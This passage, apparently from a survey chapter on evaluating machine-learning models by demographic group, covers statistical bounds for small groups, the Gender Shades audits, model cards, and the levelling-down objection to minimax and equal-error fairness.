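A more ambitious approach is to create additional test items. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the whole test set and use it to produce synthetic members of a small group. They report better estimates for minority groups than from real test data alone. The synthetic items contain no new observations, so the gain depends on the generator having learned patterns from the larger groups that also hold for the small one. The researchers train several generators and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty, but this can't reveal a mistake that all the generators share.

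### Prediction-powered smoothing

Sometimes an evaluator has many items but can get human grades for only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines those grades with automatic predictions for every item. Suppose a group has 1,000 answers and people grade 50 of them, marking 76% as correct. An automatic judge marks 84% of the same 50 as correct, and 80% of all 1,000. The judge's rate is eight points too high on the graded answers, so the estimate for the group is 80 − 8 = 72%.

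Arawjo calculates that using a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human grades is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, and advises against using a judge if the squared correlation is below 0.2. A poor judge can make the estimate worse, so a tuned version of the method gives the judge's correction less weight. At half weight, the estimate in the example would be 76 + 0.5 × (80 − 84) = 74%.

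Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, shrink each group's tuned estimate towards the value a regression predicts from the group's average automatic score. Another version also uses information from related groups, such as other task types in the same benchmark.

They tested these methods on answers from Microsoft's language model phi-4 to 9,324 questions of 34 types. Each trial used the grades for only 10% of the questions, about 27 per type. The predictions came either from the answers of an earlier model specialised in mathematics or from the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

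| Method | Mathematics model's answers | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Graded items only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned and smoothed | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Tuned and smoothed by benchmark | 7.2 | 5.9 |

With good predictions, the last method cut the error by 28%. Achieving the same reduction without it would take nearly twice as many grades. Every method's 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time. Most of the gain came from the predictions, and shrinkage towards a common average barely helped on its own.

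A second test used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, smoothing reduced the average interval width from 15 points to 7. Here the simpler smoothing method did better than the one that used related groups, once both had information about the conversations' content. Kawano and colleagues therefore provide a cross-validation score, corrected for noise in the held-out grades, for choosing a method. Ordinary cross-validation chose methods that were about as good but overstated their error severalfold.

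Both tests measure error averaged over groups, so they do not show how well smoothing estimates the minimum. The method also requires the evaluator to know how likely each item was to be selected for grading, because a larger sample does not remove selection bias.

### Confidence bounds for quantiles and CVaR

An upper confidence bound for a quantile requires only the sorted losses. Suppose a test set has 100 items and α = 10%, so each loss has a 10% chance of exceeding the true quantile. There is a 97.6% probability that at least five losses exceed it. When they do, the fifth-highest loss is above the quantile, so it serves as a 95% upper bound. The plug-in estimate is the eleventh-highest loss. Smaller values of α require more data.

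| Tail fraction α | 95% upper bound from 100 items | Fewest items that give a bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5th-highest loss | 29 |
| 5% | 2nd-highest loss | 59 |
| 1% | None | 299 |

CVaR depends on the whole tail, so it needs limits on many quantiles at once. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, obtain them in three steps:

1. For each position in the sorted list, calculate how large a share of all cases could have losses above the one observed there. Set these limits so that all of them hold together with 95% probability.
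2. Draw the worst loss distribution that fits the limits. It moves losses between two observed values up to the higher one, and losses above the highest observed value up to the maximum possible loss.
3. Calculate CVaR, or any other weighted average of quantiles, for this worst distribution.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that test items and future cases come from the same distribution. For CVaR, the loss must also have a maximum possible value, which rules out unbounded cross-entropy. Because the limits all hold simultaneously, an evaluator can switch from one quantile-based measure to another after seeing the results without losing the guarantee.

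The guarantees are much looser for the tail than for the mean. In an experiment on recognising objects in photographs, with losses between 0 and 1, the best bound on the mean was 0.055, and the actual mean was 0.048. The best bound on CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses the same bounds to choose prompts for language models.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) obtains tighter bounds. The method sorts n calibration losses, which divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If m new losses come from the same distribution, every way of spreading them over the intervals is equally likely. For example, with two calibration losses and two new ones, there are six ways. The method moves each new loss to the top of its interval, calculates the risk measure for each arrangement and takes a high quantile of the results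 as the bound.

One experiment used 200 calibration items to set how readily an image classifier reports an object, while keeping the CVaR of missed objects below a target. Snell and colleagues' bound met the target in all 1,000 trials, but it was so conservative that the classifier listed an average of 6.8 objects per image. The new bound met the target in 95.9% of trials, with an average of 3.3 objects per image. An earlier method, whose guarantee holds only for large samples, met it in 84.1% of trials, too few to count as valid.

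### When no failures appear

A model's true failure rate can be above zero even if a test finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 items without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. After 20 items, the rule gives a bound of 15%, compared with an exact bound of 14%.

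If a group has no failures in n independent items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For the bounds on ten groups to all hold at once with 95% confidence, the 3 must be raised to 5.3. Repeated answers to one prompt count as independent items only when estimating the failure rate on that prompt.

The rule also bounds CVaR if the loss has a maximum. If none of 1,000 items has any loss, at most about 0.3% of cases do. At α = 5%, CVaR is therefore at most 0.3/5, or 6%, of the maximum loss. With 100 items, the bound is 60% of the maximum.

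### Choosing and comparing models

Developers often train many models and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Suppose 20 models are all truly 70% accurate on the same worst group, which has 20 validation items. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 88%. Models tested on the same items usually share errors, which reduces the overestimate, but the developer still needs fresh data to estimate the chosen model's worst-group accuracy.

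A small validation group can also lead to choosing the wrong model. If one model's true worst-group accuracy is 70% and another's is 60%, the worse model will score higher on 20 items about a quarter of the time. With 200 items, this happens about 2% of the time. When the groups are small, a less noisy criterion can work better even if it measures something slightly different. Worst-class accuracy, for example, did well in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

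Another option is to choose the model with the best confidence bound. Snell and colleagues divide the allowed probability of error by the number of candidates so that the guarantee still holds for the chosen model. In their object recognition experiment, choosing by the CVaR bound instead of the mean bound improved the CVaR guarantee only from 0.472 to 0.453 and worsened the mean guarantee from 0.088 to 0.107.

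The bias of the minimum does not cancel when comparing two models with different patterns of group accuracy. Suppose one model is 88% accurate on all ten groups, while another is 95% accurate on nine and 87% on the tenth. With 100 items per group, the first model's measured minimum will average about 83% and the second's about 87%. The first model has the better worst group but will usually have the lower measured minimum, because any of its ten groups can score low by chance.

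Comparing the models group by group avoids this problem and uses the fact that both answered the same items. In the earlier table of invented models, version 1 raised accuracy on group C from 50% to 70%. Suppose the two models differ on six of the 20 items, with version 1 right on five of them and the original right on one. If they were equally good on group C, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so the 20-point gain could easily be luck. In group A, version 1 gets 36 fewer items right out of 900, which is far beyond chance however the two models' errors overlap. The evidence that version 1 is worse on group A is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is better on group C.

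These group comparisons also bound the change in worst-group accuracy when the worst group differs between models. If every group improves by at least d points, the new minimum is at least d points above the old one, because whichever group is now the worst started no lower than the old minimum. Suppose the corrected intervals for the gains are 1 to 4 points for group A, 2 to 9 for B and 5 to 30 for C. Worst-group accuracy has then risen by at least one point, even if the worst group is unknown. If any interval includes a loss, this argument can't establish an improvement, and the evaluator needs more items from the groups that could be the worst.

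## Reporting results by group, and how to read them

Researchers have reported face-recognition results by race, gender and age since the early 2000s, as Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. A 2018 audit of software that guesses gender from photographs made the practice widely known.

### Gender Shades and the audits that followed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, so the researchers built a more balanced test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers counted the first three as lighter and the rest as darker. About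 270 portraits show darker-skinned women. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| | Everyone | Women | Darker skin | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, and a breakdown by gender or skin type alone would have understated their error rates. The balanced test set also raised the average error rates. Lighter-skinned men make up 59% of IJB-A, and with that benchmark's mix of groups, IBM's overall error rate would have been 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

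The study reports its accuracy figures as "positive predictive value" (precision), but it appears to have swapped precision with the true positive rate. For women, it gives Face++ a positive predictive value of 78.7% and a true positive rate of 98.9%. These figures fit the numbers of men and women in the test set only if Face++ classified 78.7% of the women correctly and 98.9% of its "female" labels were correct. The error rates above are therefore the share of each group that the software misclassified.

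Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa because the European portraits tended to be sharper, and differences in image quality could have explained the results. The South African portraits were of comparable quality and covered a wide range of skin types, but error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%. They don't conclude that skin colour itself causes the errors, since it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

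Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 points, and no company achieved this by doing worse on lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

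*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of gender and skin-tone bias in image generators, cites the follow-up as evidence that publishing results by group can lead companies to change their products. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, supports this, but nobody had measured their earlier performance, so it's unclear how much they had improved.

Better gender classification also doesn't guarantee better face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. When the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

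### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each trained model, describing its intended uses, evaluation data and performance under different conditions. The card gives "unitary" results for single attributes, such as age, and "intersectional" results for combinations, such as age and gender. Developers choose the groups according to how people will use the model, and can also define them by equipment or surroundings. For race and gender, the paper recommends labels that people chose for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

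Mitchell and colleagues use a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to show why results should be reported for combinations of groups. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers, and the court saw no discrimination against Black women. But the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men. This is an example of what Kearns and colleagues call fairness gerrymandering.

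*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still uses the same two headings for results by group. Automation can save writing time, but someone has to measure the results first. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, points out that model cards only recommend reporting results by group. It proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require these results, along with prompt details, variation between runs and how often the model refuses to answer.

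### Choices that affect the conclusion

Two careful evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same system. Barocas and colleagues list the choices that can cause this, including who does the evaluation. Outside evaluators may be more credible, but they can usually only submit inputs and observe outputs, whereas developers can test each component. Developers often don't share their results.

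The choice of metric can change which group appears worse off. Bissoto and colleagues also reported results by race in their study of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model is less accurate for Black patients but less sensitive for white patients, missing 57% of their true cases compared with 40% for Black patients. AUC is nearly the same for both groups. A report that gave only one of these metrics would be correct, but the choice of metric could change which group appears to be worse served.

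A group's error rate also depends on which cases the evaluator counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the Gender Shades test, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only results in which the software was more than 99% confident. Excluding cases this way can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a system answers all 100 cases in one group and gets 95 right, but answers only 70 of 100 in another group and gets 68 right. Its accuracy on the answered cases is 95% for the first group and 97% for the second. If unanswered cases count as failures, the figures are 95% and 68%. The follow-up audit had a milder version of this problem because it left out photographs in which the software found no face.

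Absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions, as in the earlier table of invented models. With error rates, this can happen even when both groups improve. If two groups' error rates fall from 20% and 10% to 6% and 2%, the absolute gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four, but the worse-off group's error rate goes from twice the other group's to three times. Barocas and colleagues note that relative figures make the extent of a disparity easier to grasp. Publishing both groups' error rates lets readers calculate either gap.

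Other factors may differ between groups too. In the NIST tests, false non-matches were more common for Asian people than for Black or white people, but NIST warned that the time between the two photographs also differed between groups. Evaluators sometimes hold such factors constant, which can hide a real problem. Poor lighting, for example, harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light could miss the difference. When the aim is firm evidence, Barocas and colleagues prefer to test each group under a range of conditions. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory, because few account for every important factor.

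The data determine which of these checks are possible. Existing datasets are cheap but often lack group labels or enough members of small groups. Records from actual use reflect real conditions but may have the same gaps. Collecting new data costs much more, but it lets the evaluator control the conditions and ask people how they identify.

### What developers report

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards posted by October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Only 15.4% had an evaluation section, while 74.3% described training. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 47% had an evaluation section.

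About 27% of the evaluation sections, or roughly 4% of all the cards, discussed results. Most of those results were averages over a whole test set. Liang and colleagues did not count how many cards reported results by group, but the share must have been below 4% unless many cards reported them outside their evaluation sections. Their automated text analysis may have missed some results, and practice may have changed since 2022.

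Reporting on medical devices is also sparse. A review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, cited by Bissoto and colleagues, found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of devices, on age groups for fewer than 19% and on socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%. Some of that information may only describe who took part in a study, so the share of devices with performance results for each group could be even lower.

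### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has two main provisions on performance by group, both for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for the specific people or groups the system is meant to be used on. Article 13 requires similar information in the instructions for use, but only "when appropriate". Neither provision sets a minimum accuracy for any group or a maximum gap between groups.

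Under the 2024 text of the Act, most obligations for high-risk AI systems were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the US FDA has required clinical trial results to be reported by age, race and gender since 1998. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends reporting performance for relevant patient subgroups, but guidance is not binding. NIST's face-recognition reports are technical evaluations that give error rates by group. They don't set acceptable limits, which are for buyers and regulators to decide.

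### Why the best predictor can have unequal accuracy

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups. A gap between groups therefore does not always mean that a developer could have built a better model from the same information.

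Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from a patient's risk level. In each of two groups of patients, 10% of low-risk people, 40% of middle-risk people and 90% of high-risk people have the disease. The groups differ only in how many people are at each level.

| | Low risk | Middle risk | High risk | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 600 | 100 | 300 | 87% | 73% |
| Group 2 | 300 | 600 | 100 | 72% | 25% |

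The most accurate rule diagnoses the disease only in high-risk people. It is right for 90% of people at the low and high levels and 60% at the middle level, where most of group 2 is. No other rule based on risk level would be more accurate for either group, so retraining on the same information wouldn't close the accuracy gap between them. The gap still matters to group 2, since the rule misses three quarters of its cases. A developer could equalise accuracy by making more mistakes in group 1, which the next section discusses, or look for a new test that separates sick from healthy people at the middle level.

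### Adjusting for differences between groups

Pfohl and colleagues use weighted evaluation to check whether a difference such as risk level explains a gap. For group 2 in the example, it works as follows:

1. Calculate group 2's share of all the people at each risk level. It is 300/900 at the low level, 600/700 at the middle level and 100/400 at the high level.
2. Give each of the 2,000 people a weight equal to the share for their level. The weighted population then has the same mix of risk levels as group 2.
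3. Subtract the model's accuracy on the weighted population from its accuracy on group 2.

Accuracy on the full population is 79.5% without weights and 72% with them. Group 2's accuracy is also 72%, so risk level explains the whole 7.5-point gap between Group 2 and the unweighted population.

A result of zero doesn't show that the model is good. Suppose a badly fitted model also diagnoses everyone at the middle level. Its accuracy drops to 60% on both group 2 and the weighted population, so the difference is still zero, even though a better rule would raise accuracy on group 2 by 12 points. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish poor fit from a gap that would remain under the best predictor.

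The method can also understate a real difference between groups. Suppose the original rule is used, but 60% of middle-risk people in group 2 have the disease instead of 40%. The rule's accuracy is then 60% on group 2 and 61.7% on the weighted population. The difference is small because group 2 supplies 600 of the 700 middle-risk people, so group 2 is mostly being compared with itself. Reweighting only group 1 to match group 2's risk levels gives an accuracy of 72%, which is 12 points higher than group 2's. If the groups had no features in common, neither comparison would be informative.

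The variable to adjust for depends on how the groups differ. The next table shows what should match across groups under different assumptions, provided the test data are representative. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome.

| How the groups differ | Model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Different features, but the same risk for people with the same features (covariate shift) | Performance among people with the same features | Performance among people with the same features, and calibration |
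| Different outcome rates, but the same features among people with the same outcome (label shift) | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration |
| Different risk for people with the same features, for any other reason | Nothing in general | Calibration |

The first column of results applies to both good and bad models. Under covariate shift, the best model that does not use group membership is also calibrated for each group. None of the assumptions guarantees that the groups have equal overall accuracy.

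Label shift is plausible when a disease causes the same symptoms in both groups but is more common in one. Suppose 10% of the first group and 40% of the second have the disease, and the model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. Precision is then 47% in the first group and 84% in the second. A reader who expected equal precision would mistake this gap for a model failure, although the model responds to symptoms the same way in both groups and only the prevalence differs.

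In real data, we may not know which assumption holds, but the method can provide evidence. Pfohl and colleagues tested it on two prediction tasks from US census data. In the first, predicting who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other features generally did not explain the performance gaps. In the second, predicting who earned more than $50,000, the gains were smaller and the other features explained more of the gaps. Covariate shift therefore describes the income task better than it describes the insurance task.

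### Biased data can hide a failure

All these comparisons can fail if the test labels are wrong for one group. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with a disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in the first group but only 60 in the second, and the test set records the other 40 as healthy. The model finds 90 cases in the first group and 57 in the second, all of them diagnosed. Measured recall is therefore higher in the second group (95% against 90%), even though the model found only 57% of that group's actual cases.

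| | Recorded cases | Measured sensitivity | True cases | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 90% | 100 | 90% |
| Second group | 60 | 95% | 100 | 57% |

In the published results, the model would appear to work better for the second group. Neither a larger test set nor weighting by recorded features would correct this, because the model and the labels miss the same people. An evaluator would need outside evidence, such as a reliable test given to a random sample regardless of diagnosis.

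Barocas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a system used to enrol patients in a program for people with high medical needs. The study found that the system gave Black and white patients with comparable health different risk scores. The system predicted the cost of care, and hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. An evaluation that compared predicted with actual costs could have found good performance for both groups.

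Bias can also come from how people are selected into the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on recorded features or only on group membership, the best model that uses group membership remains calibrated in the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, as when sick people are more likely to be tested, the predicted risks are wrong for the full population, but the same score still corresponds to the same risk in each group. If selection depends on the outcome and also on group membership or features, the same score may correspond to different risks in different groups. A calibration check on the selected data would not reveal either problem.

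### The costs of measuring by group

Reporting by group requires someone to decide who belongs to which group, and the available categories are often crude. Gender Shades had to use the labels "male" and "female" because the products it tested did. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a study in which commercial gender classification services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. The Fitzpatrick scale is also uneven, since three of its six skin types can apply to people seen as white. Racial categories vary between countries and include people who look very different, so an acceptable average for a category can hide poor results for some of the people in it.

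Asking people how they identify avoids some mistakes, but evaluators often cannot contact the people in a dataset, so they may ask paid annotators or another AI system to guess. Barocas and colleagues warn that such guesses can be wrong and can impose an identity on someone who rejects it. Some people may not want an evaluation at all, even if it could reveal that a system fails them.

Consent is a particular problem for photographs. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from pictures that users had posted on Flickr under open licences. The users had agreed to let others reuse the pictures, but they could not have known that this would include face-recognition research. An Illinois law on biometric data has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect and use such data. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity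 to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

Publishing results by group can expose individuals, especially when groups are small. Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes test set contained only six Hispanic women over 80. If a hospital reported that a model had missed the readmissions of all six, anyone who knew that a particular woman was in this group would learn that she had returned to hospital.

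Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a possible safeguard. It adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal little about whether any one person is in the data. With a common form of noise at a moderate privacy setting, the published number of correct answers would typically be off by about 1.4. This would change the reported accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points for a group of 900 people and by seven points for a group of 20, whose small size already makes its accuracy uncertain.

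## Minimax, Pareto and equality: the levelling-down objection

If a change to a model helps one group and hurts another, someone has to decide how to weigh the gain against the loss, because the results for each group don't determine which model is better. Suppose a developer has four models and two groups of users, one with 95% of the cases and one with 5%.

| Model | Large group (%) | Small group (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) |
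|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 80 | 89.5 | 10 |
| Q | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 0 |
| R | 95 | 80 | 94.25 | 15 |
| S | 99 | 79 | 98.0 | 20 |

Five common rules give different answers.

| Rule | How it compares models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The smaller gap wins | Q |
| Minimax | The higher worst-group accuracy wins | P, Q and R tie |
| Pareto dominance | A model wins if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one | R beats P and Q, but neither R nor S beats the other |
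| Leximin | The higher worst-group accuracy wins, and the next-worst group breaks a tie | R |
| Average | The higher average accuracy wins | S |

Few people would choose Q over R, since Q is 15 points worse for the large group and no better for the small one. This is awkward for people who value equality. The choice between R and S is harder, and S is the awkward case for people who favour minimax. Out of 10,000 cases, S gets 380 more right than R in the large group and five fewer in the small group.

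### The objection, premise by premise

Philosophers call the problem with Q the levelling-down objection. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, directs it at people who think inequality is bad in itself, and not only because of its effects. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. Removing an inequality must then be an improvement in at least one way, however it comes about.
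3. One way to remove an inequality is to take something from the better-off without giving anything to the worse-off. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind.
4. Blinding the sighted would therefore be an improvement in one way.
5. But it would not be an improvement in any way.
6. So the assumption in step 1 is false.

Most egalitarians also think it is better for people to be better off, so they can say that levelling down by blinding people is wrong on balance. Parfit therefore stresses that the objection needs the stronger claim in step 5, that levelling down gains nothing at all. Some people think only the overall verdict matters, but Parfit (2012) replies that we should also reject a moral theory if it is wrong about which facts can make an outcome better.

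Temkin rejects step 5 in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks its appeal comes from a general principle he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He argues that this principle fails in cases that have nothing to do with equality. Suppose a policy changes who will be born, and the people who are born have worse lives than the others would have had. That outcome seems worse, but it is worse for nobody, because the people who are born would not otherwise have existed. The Slogan also conflicts with the idea that people should fare as they deserve. It seems bad if the wicked do better than the good, even if nobody would gain from the wicked doing less well.

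If the Slogan is false, Temkin sees little reason to deny that undeserved inequality is unfair and therefore bad in one respect. He accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, though he doesn't think it is better overall.

Even if Temkin is right, his reply does little to help a developer who wants to deploy Q. It gives one reason to prefer Q, which the large group's loss of 15 points can easily outweigh. Only someone who values nothing but equality has to choose Q. Parfit also describes egalitarians who avoid the objection entirely because they hold that inequality is unjust in certain circumstances but not bad in itself. They can object to an inequality only when removing it would help the worse-off, and moving from R to Q would not.

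All these arguments are about how well off people are, so they apply to accuracy only if higher accuracy benefits the group that gets it and harms no other group. That is plausible for medical diagnosis but not for every use of a model.

### How developers end up levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers level down without intending to when they maximise accuracy under a rule that groups must score equally. They imagine a system for predicting lung cancer that has lower recall for Black patients, so it misses more of their future cancers. The developer can raise that recall by taking the Black patients whom the system labelled low risk with the least confidence and relabelling them as high risk. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and eventually the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If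 a gap remains, the developer can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. This helps no Black patients and leaves more cancers undetected among white patients.

Requiring equal recall does not specify how high that recall must be, and the most accurate way to meet the requirement usually lowers recall for the better-off group. In the following invented example, each group has 100 patients who will develop cancer.

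| Change to the original model | Recall, Black patients | Recall, white patients | Cancers caught | Extra false alarms | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag 25 Black patients with a 40% risk | 70% | 80% | 150 | 15 | 5 |
| Also stop flagging 16 white patients with a 62.5% risk | 70% | 70% | 140 | 9 | 9 |
| Instead, flag 50 more Black patients with a 20% risk | 80% | 80% | 160 | 55 | 35 |

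The last two options both equalise recall. An algorithm that maximises accuracy will set recall at 70% for both groups, because that loses 9 correct predictions, while the other option loses 35. But it catches 20 fewer cancers than the other option would, and no more than the original model did. Changing the prediction for a patient near the decision threshold reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, when a model's confidence scores are reliable, the most accurate way to reach parity is to raise the worse-off group's rate and lower the better-off group's.

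They also ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they predicted income from census records under three rules, which called for equal rates of positive predictions, true positives and true negatives, respectively. Each time, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. An example from the IBM toolkit showed the same pattern.

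A fall in one group's rate isn't necessarily levelling down, because it may be needed to help the other group. In another demonstration on the census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues replaced the equality rule with a minimum rate for each group. This raised women's rate of positive predictions as much as the equality rule had, without lowering men's rate or accuracy, so the loss to men under the equality rule was avoidable, at least on the training data. The method uses a separate cutoff for each group, which may be illegal in areas such as credit and insurance.

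Large vision models can level down for a different reason. They often fit their training data almost perfectly, so an equality rule has little to correct, as with group DRO in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues argue in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) that many fairness methods then narrow the gap on new images by making the model worse in general. They tested these methods on 13 CelebA attributes, such as smiling, with men and women as the two groups. The table gives averages over the attributes, in per cent or percentage points. FairMixup has its own baseline because it used a smaller network.

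| Method | Accuracy, better-off group | Accuracy, worse-off group | Lower of the two recalls | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.5 | 90.1 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 94.4 | 87.9 | 52.3 | 3.8 |
| Added synthetic images | 94.4 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 14.3 |
| Standard training, smaller network | 93.9 | 91.4 | 72.9 | 8.0 |
| FairMixup, smaller network | 90.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 | 3.6 |

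Judged by the recall gaps alone, the penalty and FairMixup worked well, but both lowered recall for both groups and accuracy for the worse-off group. The penalty also widened the accuracy gap from 4.3 to 6.6 points.

The synthetic images come from Zietlow and colleagues' own method, the only one they tested that raised worst-group accuracy. The gain was just 0.2 points, and the lower recall fell slightly. Some older methods look better on recall than on accuracy. One raised the lower recall from 57.1% to 66.1% and narrowed the recall gap from 15.2 to 9.6 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Whether that counts as levelling down depends on which measure matters to the people affected. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the worst-off group's error rate and collecting more data for that group.

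### Minimax and avoidable harm

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, and Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, developed training methods that minimise the worst group's error instead of equalising errors. A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any equal-error model from the same family. The proof takes three steps:

1. An equal-error model has the same error rate e in every group, so its worst-group error is e.
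2. A minimax model has the lowest worst-group error that any available model achieves. Call it m. Then m ≤ e.
3. No group has an error above m under the minimax model, so no group has an error above e.

This result allows ties. P, Q and R all have the highest worst-group accuracy, so Q is a minimax model. A developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy might deploy Q and impose 15 points of needless error on the large group. Martinez and colleagues call this unnecessary harm. To prevent it, they consider only models that no other model dominates, here R and S, and then apply minimax, which selects R.

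Diana and colleagues offer a repair that also works as a compromise:

minimise the average error, subject to R_k ≤ γ for every group k

Here R_k is the error rate of group k and γ is a cap that the developer chooses. If γ is the lowest achievable worst-group error, the selected model has the lowest average error among the models that achieve it. No available model can dominate the selected one, because a dominating model would also meet the cap and have a lower average error, so it would have been selected instead.

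In the four-model example, a cap of 20% selects R. Raising the cap to 21% makes S eligible, and average accuracy rises from 94.25% to 98%. Diana and colleagues recommend trying several caps because a small increase in the worst group's error can sometimes greatly reduce the average error.

A cap can also apply to one kind of error, such as false positives. The objective then has to include the average error, because a model that never predicts the positive label has no false positives. On COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% for every group gave an overall error of 39%, and eliminating false positives raised it to 44%.

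Martinez and colleagues prove that an equal-error model is also the minimax model if no other model dominates it. Minimax and equality therefore disagree only when equality would require needless errors for some group. This is likely when the available information predicts outcomes better for one group than for another, as in the earlier example of patients at different risk levels.

Diana and colleagues compared the two rules on COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex. Under minimax training, the worst group had an error rate of about 32.5% and the best about 29.5%. Under equal-error training, every group's error rate was between 38% and 39%, so the worst-off group's error rate was about six points higher than under minimax. In principle, raising the other groups' error rates to 32.5% would have been enough to make them equal. But the models were linear, and a linear model can't always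 change one group's errors without affecting the others. The training algorithm may also have missed a better solution. These results are on the training data, so they show what the two rules select but not how well the models would do on new defendants.

A second comparison, on bicycle rental data grouped by season, shows levelling down in its simplest form. The equal-error model differed from the minimax model only in having higher errors in autumn and winter.

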